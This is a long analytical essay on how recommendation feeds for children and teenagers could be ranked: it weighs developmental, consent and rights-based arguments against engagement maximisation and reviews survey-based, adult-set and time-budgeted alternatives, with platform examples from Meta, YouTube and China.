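Psychologists have good evidence that self-control improves with age. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. On average, appetite for new and exciting experiences peaked at about 19, while self-regulation kept improving into the mid-twenties. Reasoning in calm conditions reached adult levels at about 16. The researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so some of the differences could reflect when the participants were born.

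Claims about the "immature brain" often go well beyond the evidence. Different brain regions and abilities level off at different ages, so there is no single age, such as the popular 25, at which the brain is finished. Brain scans show average differences between age groups, but the groups overlap a good deal, so scans can't show whether a particular 15-year-old is able to put down her phone. They also can't show that feeds harm anyone, which requires studying the effects of feeds directly. A standard based on full brain maturity would also have to protect 20-year-olds.

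A responsive brain also has advantages, since an appetite for novelty helps young people learn and become independent of their parents. In *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the UN convention, asks governments to pay specific attention to the earliest years, when brain plasticity is greatest. It says that precautions "may be required", depending on the technology's design and purpose.

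For adolescents, the social side of a platform may matter as much as self-control. Zhao, in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, attributes their particular vulnerability to a heightened need for identity and peer approval. She suggests removing like counts and encouraging responses such as "I relate" instead, which a company could do without changing its ranking objective.

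Six-year-olds have less self-control than 12- or 16-year-olds, but an adult can usually take the tablet away. Many 12-year-olds have their own phones and much less self-control than they will have at 20. A 16-year-old who takes time to choose her settings may reason about as well as an adult, and her choice deserves similar respect. Her scrolling at midnight, with her friends' reactions on the screen, is weaker evidence of what she wants. The science therefore supports giving more weight to her settings than to her viewing time.

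### Consent and leaving

One argument for a different standard is that children's continued use of a platform doesn't show that they accept how it treats them. A platform can say that its adult users accepted the terms and are free to leave, but on this argument children never meaningfully accepted the terms, and many would lose touch with their friends by leaving.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants companies that rely on consent to obtain it before they process a child's data. The consent must be informed and freely given, and should come from the child or a parent, depending on the child's age and capacity. When a ten-year-old enters a false birth date, nobody has given such consent. A parent who does agree knows little about what the ranking formula rewards.

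Children find it hard to leave an app partly because they would need to leave together. In a class of 25, perhaps 20 children would prefer that nobody used it, but each of them would rather use it than be the only one without it. All 25 will then use it every day, and the company's retention figures will look the same as if all 25 loved it. Letting each child opt out may change nothing, but a rule for the whole class could give most of them what they want.

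Adults have more control than children over whom they spend time with, though they rarely read the terms either, and many stay on a platform only because their friends are there. A 13-year-old whose classmates arrange everything on an app can't change schools to avoid it.

An objection based on lack of consent could also count against school, bedtime and even a feed designed entirely for children's benefit, since children don't consent to those either. Schapiro deals with a similar problem by comparing children with an adult student, who accepts the teacher's right to choose the reading by joining the course. Children never accepted adults' authority, so adults have to justify it by how they use it. Similarly, a company that can't defend a child's feed by saying the child agreed to it might have to show that the feed is good for the child.

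Younger children are less able to consent to a platform's terms, while teenagers find it harder to leave. A six-year-old can't consent to data processing, but she loses few friends if she gives up a video app. A 16-year-old may understand fairly well what she is agreeing to and still risk her social life by leaving. A 12-year-old has both problems. She is below the minimum age on most large platforms, but she may be left out if her classmates have joined anyway and she hasn't.

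### The UN Convention

An argument from rights doesn't need a theory of what children lack. It starts from the claims that children hold certain rights and that the design of feeds affects them, and concludes that whoever designs or regulates a feed has to take those rights into account. Four articles of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) are especially relevant:

- Article 3 contains the best-interests standard ("a primary consideration").
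- Article 12 lets children who can form their own views express them on matters that affect them, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity.
- Article 17 protects access to information from diverse sources, and encourages guidelines against harmful material.
- Article 31 recognises the child's right to rest, leisure and play.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds governments. Article 3 names courts, legislatures, administrative authorities and welfare institutions, but not ordinary companies. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applies the best-interests standard to the "design, management and use" of the digital environment in General Comment 25, a non-binding interpretation of the treaty. It wants governments to make businesses assess their effects on children's rights and publish the results. *Children's Rights*,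 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the United States is the notable exception among countries in not having ratified the treaty. Most of the platforms in the recent trials are based there.

Treating children's interests as "a primary consideration" is a demanding standard, but it leaves room for other considerations. A company could rank by engagement within strict limits and argue that it considers children's interests when it sets those limits. The Committee doesn't prescribe what a ranking formula should maximise, but it says recommendation systems shouldn't put paid content with a commercial or political motive ahead of children's choices or their right to information. It also wants governments to ban profiling children for commercial purposes, and suggests that they may need to regulate designs that undermine children's development.

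One passage goes further and says governments should ensure that filtering systems "are not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". The Committee was presumably objecting to manipulative influence, since the surrounding paragraphs are about manipulation and freedom of thought. Taken literally, though, the passage would also rule out a bedtime reminder, or a comedy recommended to cheer a child up.

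Article 12 protects the views that children express, and a child who lingers on a video isn't expressing a view about how the feed should work. Defenders of engagement tend to overlook this distinction, though they can say that behavioural data includes children who would never answer a consultation. The Committee wants providers to engage actively with children and consider their opinions when developing products. Its own consultation involved 709 children in 28 countries.

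Those children also described what they would lose. One said that digital technology "introduced me to major aspects of how I identify myself". The Committee wants restrictions on children's access to information to be lawful and necessary, and content controls to block only harmful material. It warns that parental monitoring can prevent a child from reaching a helpline, and says that children shouldn't need parental permission to use online counselling. A standard meant to serve the convention could therefore violate it by giving parents complete control of a teenager's feed.

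The rights stay the same as a child grows up, but their application changes. The Committee refers to children's "evolving capacities" and notes that competence develops unevenly across areas. Adults will mostly judge what best serves a six-year-old's interests, although she can say what she enjoys. A 12-year-old can explain what she dislikes about autoplay, and a company should have a good reason if it ignores her. At 16, privacy and confidential access to information carry much more weight, including against parents. Article 31 matters at every age, because an endless feed offers leisure but can also take away rest.

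### Objections to a separate standard

Many adults have the weaknesses that these arguments attribute to children, including the poor self-control that Allcott and colleagues found behind much of adults' app use. If weak self-control justifies a different feed for children, it seems to justify one for those adults too. Many critics of engagement maximisation accept this, but they can also reply that overruling an adult for her own good wrongs her in a way that sending a six-year-old to bed does not. A similar weakness can therefore justify a default for adults and a firm rule for children. This reply becomes less convincing as the child approaches 18.

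Teenagers are competent in many areas. Gheaus (2015) notes in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* that claims about children's abilities apply differently to different age groups, and elsewhere discusses the view that many children already have "local autonomy", the ability to govern themselves in some parts of life. A 15-year-old may judge music, or her own friendships, better than any adult who regulates her feed. Zhao describes two opposite mistakes. Adults who assume that children have little agency may overprotect them and hold back their development, while those who assume full capacity overlook their vulnerability. A single rule for everyone under 18 would probably restrict some of them too much and protect others too little.

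Gheaus points out that even justified paternalism has a drawback, because it makes children's desires more likely to go unmet. Adults who have decided that a child's choices don't count may also stop asking about them. Schapiro's conditions offer some protection, since she thinks adults should give principled reasons for their restrictions, even when a child can't yet fully grasp those reasons. A platform that followed this advice would tell a 14-year-old why her feed differed from her older sister's, and would give a reason she might one day accept.

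The most serious objection is that protecting children's development can mean treating childhood as mere preparation. Gheaus adapts Brennan's thought experiment about a pill that instantly turns a child into an adult. In Gheaus's version, the pill replaces a reasonably good childhood with an equally long stretch of reasonably good adulthood. Anyone who thinks childhood has value only as a route to adulthood should be willing to take it. Gheaus argues that childhood has value in itself, partly because children are better able than adults to imagine, experiment for its own sake and enjoy learning without worrying about mastery. She doesn't settle whether a stretch of childhood is worth more or less than an equal stretch of adulthood, and she warns that the thought experiment has limits, since a childhood may be part of what makes someone the adult she becomes.

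If Gheaus is right, a feed tuned only to produce accomplished 25-year-olds would also fail children, however educational it was. The 12-year-old's two hours of videos may have been worth something just because they were fun. But this only partly defends the feed, because the goods Gheaus describes involve curiosity, variety and activity, and a child who lets autoplay choose one prank video after another gets relatively little of these.

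### Whether the fault lies in the objective

Some of these arguments would be far weaker if companies kept engagement as the objective but accepted much tighter limits. For example, a feed could stop after half an hour, have no autoplay or night-time notifications, show nothing harmful, and run on a platform that children can leave without losing their friends. Within that half-hour, it would still pick the videos with the highest predicted engagement.

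This feed would answer most of the developmental argument, because a child who finds it hard to stop would no longer have to stop unaided. It would also make leaving easier. But a six-year-old's impulses would still decide what filled the half-hour, so the feed would barely weaken the argument from authority. The argument from formation would also still apply, since a company that maximised engagement over several years would still profit from cultivating whichever tastes were easiest to satisfy. A rule requiring variety would reduce that incentive but not remove it.

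| Argument | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 16 | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong | Moderate | Weak | A different objective |
| Formation | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | A different objective, or at least required variety |
| Development | Strong, though adults can step in | Strong | Moderate | Stronger limits |
| Consent and leaving | Strong on consent only | Strong on both | Strong on leaving only | Stronger limits, and a duty to show benefit |
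| Rights | Strongest on protection | Strong on protection and being heard | Strongest on being heard, information and privacy | Limits and a say for children |

The ratings are rough, and people who reject Schapiro's view of authority or Skelton's view of welfare would lower the ratings in the top row. Someone who rejects both views could still support strict limits for every minor.

The case against maximising engagement is thus strongest for younger children, whom the large platforms officially exclude, and weaker for 16-year-olds, who are among the heaviest users of ranked feeds. A company or regulator could more easily justify a different objective for a 16-year-old if she would choose it herself.

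## Optimising for what young users value on reflection

A 16-year-old may watch one kind of video at midnight and wish the next day that she had watched another. In *Better Feeds*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) in March 2025, Moehring and colleagues make a detailed proposal for ranking feeds by what users prefer on reflection. Platforms would still personalise feeds, but optimise them for long-term user value instead of predicted engagement.

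They define long-term user value as outcomes that match a person's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". The person decides what those are, so the value need not be educational. A girl who wants to improve at chess and a girl who wants to laugh after school would get different feeds, and neither would count as better.

Adults would get a choice of feeds, including at least one that aims at long-term value. Moehring and colleagues think that a choice may not protect minors well enough, so they want platforms to make that kind of feed the default for minors. A platform that knows too little about what has long-term value for minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed instead. Moehring and colleagues recognise that non-personalised feeds have drawbacks, but this requirement is partly meant to push companies to do the research, since they profit from personalisation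 and would not want to lose it.

Under the rule, each company would choose its own method, and Moehring and colleagues don't specify how much information is enough. A company could survey a few hundred 17-year-olds and claim to understand minors. The condition also appears to concern minors as a group, so a 13-year-old with a new account could get a personalised feed based on what other teenagers had said.

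Platforms could still use behavioural data. Moehring and colleagues distinguish signals by whether the user acted on impulse, how much effort the action took, whether it states a preference or only suggests one, and how clear its meaning is. Saving a video or searching for a topic rates well on most of these criteria, while resharing a link without opening it rates badly. Moehring and colleagues trust users' own settings most. Where those are missing, they would look at which accounts a user follows, at survey answers, and then at predictions based on other people's answers.

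Long watch time fits this scheme poorly. Moehring and colleagues class it as deliberate and effortful, though ambiguous, but the 12-year-old who watched two hours of autoplayed videos made almost no choices and put in very little effort.

### Predicting the answers

Hardly anyone answers a survey about any given video, so a platform that wants to rank by survey answers has to predict them:

1. It shows a one-question survey to a small random sample of users just after they have seen a video.
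2. It trains a model on the answers, so that the model learns which combinations of viewer, video and behaviour go with a favourable one.
3. It uses the model to estimate how likely every other user is to give a favourable answer about each candidate video.
4. It multiplies that estimate by a weight and adds the result to the value model.

Take the teenager who could see either of two videos next. On predicted finishing and liking alone, video A scored 0.80 and video B 0.75. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that she would call A worth her time and a 60% chance for B, and the company sets the weight on this prediction at 0.5:

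- Video A: 0.80 + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.95
- Video B: 0.75 + (0.5 × 0.60) = 1.05

B now leads. It overtakes A only when the weight exceeds one-sixth, so A would still win at a weight of 0.1, by 0.83 to 0.81. A company can therefore truthfully say it ranks by survey answers while giving them too little weight to change what most teenagers see.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system of this kind for Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta asks a random sample of users to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small extra model learns to estimate the chance of a favourable answer from the main ranking model's predictions, such as the chance of a like. The system modestly boosts videos with a high estimate and moves those with a low one down. When Meta's earlier rule of thumb labelled a video as matching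 a user's interests, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the new model, so more than a third of the new model's matches are still wrong. In tests on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Meta lost no engagement by using the survey, which gives some hope that companies will adopt such systems voluntarily. But answering the survey question takes little reflection. A 12-year-old who watches prank videos every afternoon could honestly say that another one matches her interests and still wish at the end of the month that she had watched fewer.

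The predictions can also be weak. Staff from one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between predicted and actual answers is typically about 0.2. If both follow bell curves, a model with that correlation picks the video the user would rate higher only 56% of the time when choosing between two. It can still improve a feed noticeably when it has many videos to choose from. If it picks the video with the highest predicted answer out of 100, the user's actual rating will on average be half a standard deviation above their rating of a typical video.

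### What non-engagement signals have changed

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues drew on were using surveys about individual items by early 2024. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a later commentary, describes surveys as far from pervasive in recommendation because they need careful design, produce noisy answers and annoy people. Both accounts could be right if many companies run surveys but few give the answers much weight in ranking.

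Pinterest is the best-known company to promote non-engagement signals. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, has warned that careless ranking can bring up the "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today. The company combines in-app surveys with separate assessments of content quality, generally made by people labelling content by hand (Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*). It asks users about qualities such as inspiration and personal relevance, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that it uses the answers to evaluate new ranking models before launch and to diagnose problems. The answers can then help the company stop a bad change, but they don't directly determine what a young user sees next.

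Many of the published results come from leaked Facebook documents, which Cunningham and colleagues collected. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it trained a model on clicks on the small X that dismisses a post. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

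Companies have found it much harder to improve people's lives in general. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Narrow aims are more realistic. Workshop participants thought a platform could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but would struggle to raise their general well-being. A company that promised minors long-term value could probably show that they had fewer bad experiences, but not that they were happier.

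The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, which left well-being unchanged, fits this pattern. It also shows why it matters who picks the aim. The researchers chose which qualities to promote, and users reported a worse experience mainly in two groups, one shown extra news stories and the other shown posts that challenged political stereotypes, often from accounts they didn't follow. In a third group, where the ranking moved compassionate and curious posts up and insults down, political hostility fell without a significant decline in reported experience. Posts that are good for public debate can evidently make a feed worse for the person reading it, so a ranking that replaces engagement doesn't automatically serve the user.

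The small rise in time spent on X suggests that its ranking could be improved with little loss of engagement, because X's own ranking can't have been maximising the time users spent there.

### Telling the feed what to show

A platform doesn't have to guess what users want if they say so, but few do. Meta found in 2021 that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Because the same choice gave such different results depending on the default, neither figure shows how many people want like counts hidden. Meta's internal research in 2022 also found that young users rarely change their settings, and that some found trying to change their notifications overwhelming. These findings, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, support the decision by Moehring and colleagues to give minors a better default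 instead of another settings menu.

Controls are getting easier to use. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to its short videos in October 2025 (Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025)). Jonathan Stray told Hendrix in early 2024 that within a few years people would be able to ask TikTok, in ordinary words, for fewer videos about trains. Companies have begun to offer this. In December 2025 Instagram introduced a page that lists the topics its system has inferred a user likes and lets the user type in others to see more or less of. In February 2026 Threads, another Meta app, began adjusting users' feeds for three days after they post a request starting with "Dear Algo". Those posts are public, so this is a poor way for a 15-year-old to ask for videos about being gay.

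More ambitious tools let people design whole feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists several for the social network Bluesky, and *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a research tool that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. A 16-year-old who likes programming might enjoy these tools, but most of her classmates will never open them.

Controls that accept plain language should help people who know what they want but can't find the right menu. In the experiment that compared interviews with forms, feeds based on interviews did better against the baseline. But people at the 2024 workshop doubted that users who won't press a button would write whole sentences. Timing may matter more than format. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold through measures such as prompting people or making the controls easier to find.

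A platform also has to decide what to do when a user's request conflicts with their later behaviour. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to honour stated preferences, but Kaplan and colleagues found that many TikTok feeds filled up with an unwanted topic again once the account resumed watching it. Suppose a 14-year-old asks for fewer dieting videos and then lingers on the next one. If her request is only a small negative weight in the value model, enough lingering will outweigh it. The company could instead keep dieting videos out of her feed until she chooses to withdraw the request.

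### Whether an eight-year-old can answer

To answer "Was this video worth your time?", an 8-year-old has to compare the video with whatever else she might have done and judge it by aims she may not have. Even adults give answers that are hard to use. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which explains why YouTube has tried a scale that runs from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Few 8-year-olds could tell the top two ratings apart. Answers also change with small differences in wording, such as whether people are asked if a post made them angry or if it would make others angry.

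Companies have published little about how minors understand these questions. In *Retentive Relevance*, a study from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of a new survey question on eight adults before using it in 18 countries.

An 8-year-old can probably answer simpler questions, such as whether a video scared her or whether she wants another one about sharks. Responding to pictures, as in StoryTime, may be easier still. Such answers are explicit signals, and a platform that used them would serve her better than one that measured viewing time. But they concern what she enjoys and what upsets her, while long-term user value is supposed to be about her considered aims. If Skelton is right, a better survey can't uncover those aims, because she hasn't formed most of them yet.

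A younger child who joins a large platform with a false birth date gets the surveys and predictions meant for a teenager, and her answers make the data on teenagers slightly worse. Applied strictly, Moehring and colleagues' rule would give most younger children a non-personalised feed, unless platforms relied on something other than the children's own views. They allow for this by listing guidance from public health authorities among the ways to learn what is valuable to minors. Adults would then decide what the feed is for, which may be right for an 8-year-old but differs from the aim in Moehring and colleagues' definition.

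### The teenager now and the adult later

A 15-year-old can say what she values, but she might disagree when she is older. Moehring and colleagues suggest that platforms could survey older users about their experiences when they were younger. They also cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z respondents wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, while far fewer said the same of YouTube or Netflix. The poll is weak evidence about ranking, because all of these services recommend videos or posts, and people may wish an app didn't exist mainly because it is hard to leave while their friends use it.

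Adults looking back on their teens know how things turned out, whereas a 15-year-old can't yet tell whether a year of late nights has hurt her at school, or whether her interest in weight-loss videos will pass. But adults' judgements come years later. Someone who is 25 in 2026 was 13 in about 2014, two years before Instagram began ranking its feed by predicted engagement, so her regrets are about a product that no longer exists. Asking 18-year-olds about being 15 would shorten the delay to three years.

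The feed may also have shaped the adult who judges it. A 25-year-old woman whose feed gave her a taste for celebrity gossip as a teenager may now be grateful for it. Another may wish she had spent her evenings on mathematics instead, but she could be undervaluing what was good about being 15. Gheaus argues that childhood matters for its own sake, which is a reason not to judge the feed solely by the ambitions someone has at 25.

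Companies may do best to use the two kinds of answer for different purposes. A teenager's answer the next morning is good evidence of which harmless videos she values, and by 16 she has a fair claim to decide. Adults' regrets are more useful for finding slow harms that she can't see yet. A company could rank videos by the teenager's answers and use the adults' regrets to set limits. If most former users regretted watching weight-loss videos and most current teenagers wanted them, the company could restrict those videos for 13-year-olds and let 17-year-olds lift the restriction.

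### Missing answers

People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. Suppose 1,000 teenagers see a video, and half think it was worth their time. If 4% of the satisfied teenagers answer the survey and 1% of the others do, the company gets 20 favourable answers and 5 unfavourable ones. It will conclude that 80% of the teenagers thought the video was worth their time.

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* examines this problem in a large commercial system that uses predicted survey answers in its ranking. The usual correction gives more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. In the example, each favourable answer would count for 25 teenagers and each unfavourable one for 100, which restores the true split of 500 to 500.

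To correct for who answers the survey, the company has to know how likely each person was to respond. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated this from age, region, time on the platform and past behaviour. The correction works if people who are similar on those measures also feel similarly about the video, but it fails if two teenagers have the same record and only the contented one answers. A teenager who can't stop scrolling may well be among the least likely to pause for a questionnaire, in which case the survey would miss the users whose regret matters most.

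Predictions can also be worse for unusual users. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that a model's performance varied across people and kinds of content, and that they might need to collect extra answers to correct this. Without those answers, predictions for a teenager with a rare illness would be based largely on healthy teenagers.

### When the answer becomes the target

Bakhshi and colleagues compared how well three survey questions helped predict whether a user would come back the next day. They started with a model based on the user's behaviour and added the answer to one question at a time.

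| Question added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |

Bakhshi and colleagues chose the question about returning and used its predicted answer in ranking a video feed. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and uses of "Not interested" fell by 2.6%. They promise in the paper's subtitle to capture long-term user value, but acknowledge that two weeks of results can't establish longer-run effects.

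A more serious problem is that they judged the questions by whether the answers predicted a return visit. A 12-year-old who watches more than she wants to would accurately answer "very likely". Because she is only forecasting her behaviour, her answer doesn't show whether she is glad of the habit or would like to break it. "Worth your time" is closer to what Moehring and colleagues mean by value, but it did not improve the forecast. Perhaps a judgement about one video is too minor to affect whether someone returns the next day. But if what people find worthwhile is largely separate from what brings them back, a company that selects questions by how well they predict retention will discard the ones that measure value.

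Companies can also pick survey questions whose answers suit other goals. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That was arguably a good purpose, but it meant the survey partly confirmed what the company had already decided.

Creators will adapt as well. They already urge viewers to like their videos when they think it helps their ranking, and they could also urge them to tick "worth your time". They might also make videos that only seem worthwhile. Many teenagers would give a high rating to a video about the habits of successful students without ever adopting one. As with watching time, software that searches millions of videos for the highest predicted rating will select those that are best at getting high ratings, whether or not they are worthwhile.

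As a safeguard, the company could ask teenagers a second question a month later, whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and never train the ranking on their replies. If predicted "worth your time" scores kept rising while those replies stayed flat, the ranking would probably have learned to raise survey scores without giving teenagers more of what they value on reflection. An outside body could ask the second question instead, as Moehring and colleagues propose with their surveys of user regret. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already run regular surveys of people's experiences online without needing any data from the platforms.

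## Optimising for aims that adults set for children

An 8-year-old may not yet have the considered aims she would be asked about in a survey, but the adults around her have many for her. They want her to learn to read, watch good stories, try more than one thing and stop in time for dinner. A platform could rank the videos it shows her by how well they serve those aims.

Parents and teachers have long chosen books and television programmes to suit their aims for children. A teacher can do this on a hunch, but a recommender system needs a number for every item, so someone has to decide what to count and who counts it.

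### Learning goals

In the simplest version, parents or teachers decide which skills matter, and an app tests the child before and after each activity to find out how much it teaches. An activity teaches her only if she does it, so the system still has to predict engagement:

$$\text{expected learning}=P(\text{she plays})\times\text{gain if she plays}$$

Suppose that a 7-year-old is behind in reading, and the app counts how many new words she can read after a game.

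| Game | Chance she plays it | New words if she plays | Expected new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game with a few road signs | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Word puzzle | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Spelling drill | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

A platform might have a racing game, a puzzle and a drill to offer a child. A system that maximised engagement would offer the racing game. One that considered only how much each game teaches would offer the drill, which she would nearly always skip. A system that ranked games by expected learning would offer the puzzle, and would count engagement only because she has to play a game to learn from it.

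Even an educational app may not rank games by the aims that adults set for children. Baldominos and Quintana (2019), in *Data-Driven Interaction Review of an Ed-Tech Application*, tested recommendations in Smile and Learn, a Spanish app with 107 games for children aged 2 to 10. For about seven weeks in late 2018, they randomly assigned each child to one of three methods for choosing the first three of up to seven recommended games. One method picked the most popular games, another picked games that similar children had played, and the third picked at random.

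| Method | Recommended games played per child | Time spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 6.7 | 20 minutes |
| Similar children's games | 4.2 | 13 minutes |
| Random | 4.8 | 12 minutes |

Recommending by popularity clearly did best, and personalising by similar children did no better than chance. But the averages leave out children who ignored the recommendations, so they don't show which method led the most children to try something. Baldominos and Quintana also didn't measure learning. A child who spends 20 minutes on a counting game may be learning to count, or she may already know how and play because she likes the music.

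Among several ideas for future work, the study suggests ranking by competences, to suit preferences that parents and educators have set in advance. It didn't test this, so it doesn't show how much such a ranking would reduce playing time. Whoever orders the list does have influence, since the first position drew more than twice as many clicks as the last.

A learning objective suits an app that a child uses for half an hour of practice better than it suits her whole leisure time. If the app optimises for the number of new words she learns, it will favour whatever teaches them fastest, even if she comes to dislike reading. And if Gheaus is right that childhood has value in itself, an afternoon can be good for a child without teaching her anything.

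### Quality on YouTube

YouTube uses a broader idea of what is good for children. Its quality principles, introduced in 2021, favour videos that encourage kindness, healthy habits, curiosity, imaginative play, life skills and an interest in other people and places. According to YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content*, low-quality videos include those that are heavily promotional, encourage dangerous pranks, have jumbled plots or put familiar characters in inappropriate situations.

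YouTube uses the principles to raise high-quality "made for kids" videos in its recommendations and to decide what goes into YouTube Kids. Based on the same principles, it can also restrict advertising on a low-quality video, or suspend a channel that focuses on such videos from the programme through which creators earn money.

Child development specialists helped write the principles, but YouTube does the scoring, and its guidance to creators includes no scores or weights. A parent therefore can't tell whether a thoughtful video about friendship would outrank a mediocre one that children watch for twice as long.

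YouTube counts joy and fun as marks of quality in content for teenagers, alongside curiosity and reliable information about mental health. It also lists themes that may be harmless in one video but a problem for some teenagers when repeated, such as idealised bodies, an obsession with wealth, and aggression. YouTube's *Best practices for teen content* states that the company reduces repeated recommendations of this material. Checking this would require looking at a teenager's whole week of recommendations, because each video might be acceptable on its own.

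YouTube reports that viewing of high-quality content in YouTube Kids has risen by more than 45% since it began applying the principles to the app's recommendations (YouTube's *Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive*). This is weak evidence that children's feeds improved, because the company defined and measured quality itself. Also, if total viewing in the app rose by as much over the same period, the share that went to high-quality content didn't change.

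The effect on creators may matter more. Ryan's World, a channel with over 33 million subscribers, began with toy reviews and moved towards science experiments and imaginative skits. Other creators replaced junk food in their videos with healthy food. These are the company's own success stories, but they show how an objective can improve what creators make as well as what the system picks.

### Creators who chase the score

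YouTube had already adjusted its ranking in 2019 to help people find "quality family content". Engadget (2019) reported that some creators lost a lot of views and that the company didn't explain what it meant by quality. Honest creators couldn't aim for a standard that hadn't been explained to them, but once YouTube published its principles, less scrupulous creators could aim for them too.

The easiest way to cheat is to make a video look educational. YouTube classes "deceptively educational" videos as low quality, meaning those that promise to teach colours or numbers but contain wrong or useless information. AI has made such videos very cheap to produce. In February 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of 1,000 recommended Shorts, YouTube's short videos. According to Geo News' *Study finds YouTube algorithm pushing AI-generated 'Junk' content to children*, the analysis found that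 YouTube often recommended low-quality AI-generated videos to children, including some from channels that claimed to teach toddlers the alphabet or animal names.

In April more than 200 child advocacy groups and experts asked YouTube to ban such videos from its children's platform (Fortune, 2026). By June the company had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify more. Some people who make videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown was penalising them too (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). In July YouTube changed its rules to cut advertising money for low-effort "inauthentic content" (Pal, 2026, *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*).

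Any such policy will penalise some honest creators. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 faceless channels are junk, and that a detector catches 90% of the junk but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 junk channels and 45 honest ones, so a third of the channels it flags are honest. A detector that required stronger evidence would flag fewer honest channels but let more junk reach toddlers.

A better test would be to check whether toddlers can name more colours after watching a video about them. Creators would find this much harder to fake. Nobody could run the test on millions of videos, but a company could run it on a sample of the most-watched ones, where a bad score does the most damage.

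### Variety and stopping

A feed made up entirely of excellent videos about sharks would still be a poor one for most 12-year-olds. Variety is a property of the whole feed, so a platform has to measure it across everything a child sees. If *pᵢ* is the share of her viewing that goes to topic *i*, one common measure is the effective number of topics:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

On a measure of viewing variety, a child who splits her time evenly between five topics scores 5, while one who spends 90% of it on pranks and 10% on drawing scores about 1.2. The platform could give extra weight to videos that raise a low score, and child development experts could set the target score for each age.

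The target for variety should be lower for very young children. Gómez and colleagues want evaluators to look for a balance between how much young children like repetition and how quickly they develop. A 3-year-old who asks for the same song again and again may be learning it, but a narrow feed is more worrying for a 12-year-old.

The measure is only as good as the topic labels. If the platform counts school pranks, car pranks and pranks on siblings as separate topics, the 12-year-old's feed will look varied. A feed that mixes five kinds of low-quality video could also score well. Introducing new topics through what a child already likes probably works best. YouTube says it aims to do this, for example by following a video on how rockets fly with one on how to draw a rocket.

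Time can be part of the objective as well. An ordinary time limit leaves the ranking alone, but with a time budget the system chooses the set of videos that does the most good in the minutes available:

$$\max_{S}\sum_{i\in S}v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in S}t_i\le T$$

Here *S* is the set of videos, *vᵢ* is the value of video *i* by whatever standard the adults chose, *tᵢ* is its length, and *T* is the budget.

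Suppose a parent allows 40 minutes of viewing. The catalogue has a 40-minute clip compilation worth 15, a 20-minute nature film worth 12, and several 10-minute cartoons worth 4 each. The film and two cartoons also take 40 minutes but are worth 20 in total, so they are a better choice than the compilation. Length counts in a video's favour when a platform rewards viewing time, but counts against it under a time budget, because every minute could have gone to something else.

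The budget also lets the system plan an ending. It can finish with a complete story instead of stopping the child halfway through one, and tell her when two cartoons are left. To see whether this works, the platform could record how often children stop at the planned end without asking for more time, and parents could report how often they had to take the tablet away. But a child who uses up her budget in one app can open another.

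### Approved pools and China's minors' mode

Adults can also decide in advance what a child is able to watch, as public broadcasters have long done. At CBeebies, the BBC's channel for children under seven, editors choose every programme, and because the public pays for the channel through a licence fee, no advertiser profits when a child watches for another half-hour. A children's service can do without a quality score if an editor judges each programme before adding it. Editors can't easily do this for a platform with billions of videos, which is why approved pools are small.

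China has built the most ambitious system of this kind. It began in 2019 with time limits on short-video apps. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a guideline for a "minors' mode" that covers phones, apps and app stores, so a parent can turn it on everywhere with one switch. Phone makers including Xiaomi and Honor and platforms including WeChat and Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok) released instructions for using it in April 2025, according to MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025).

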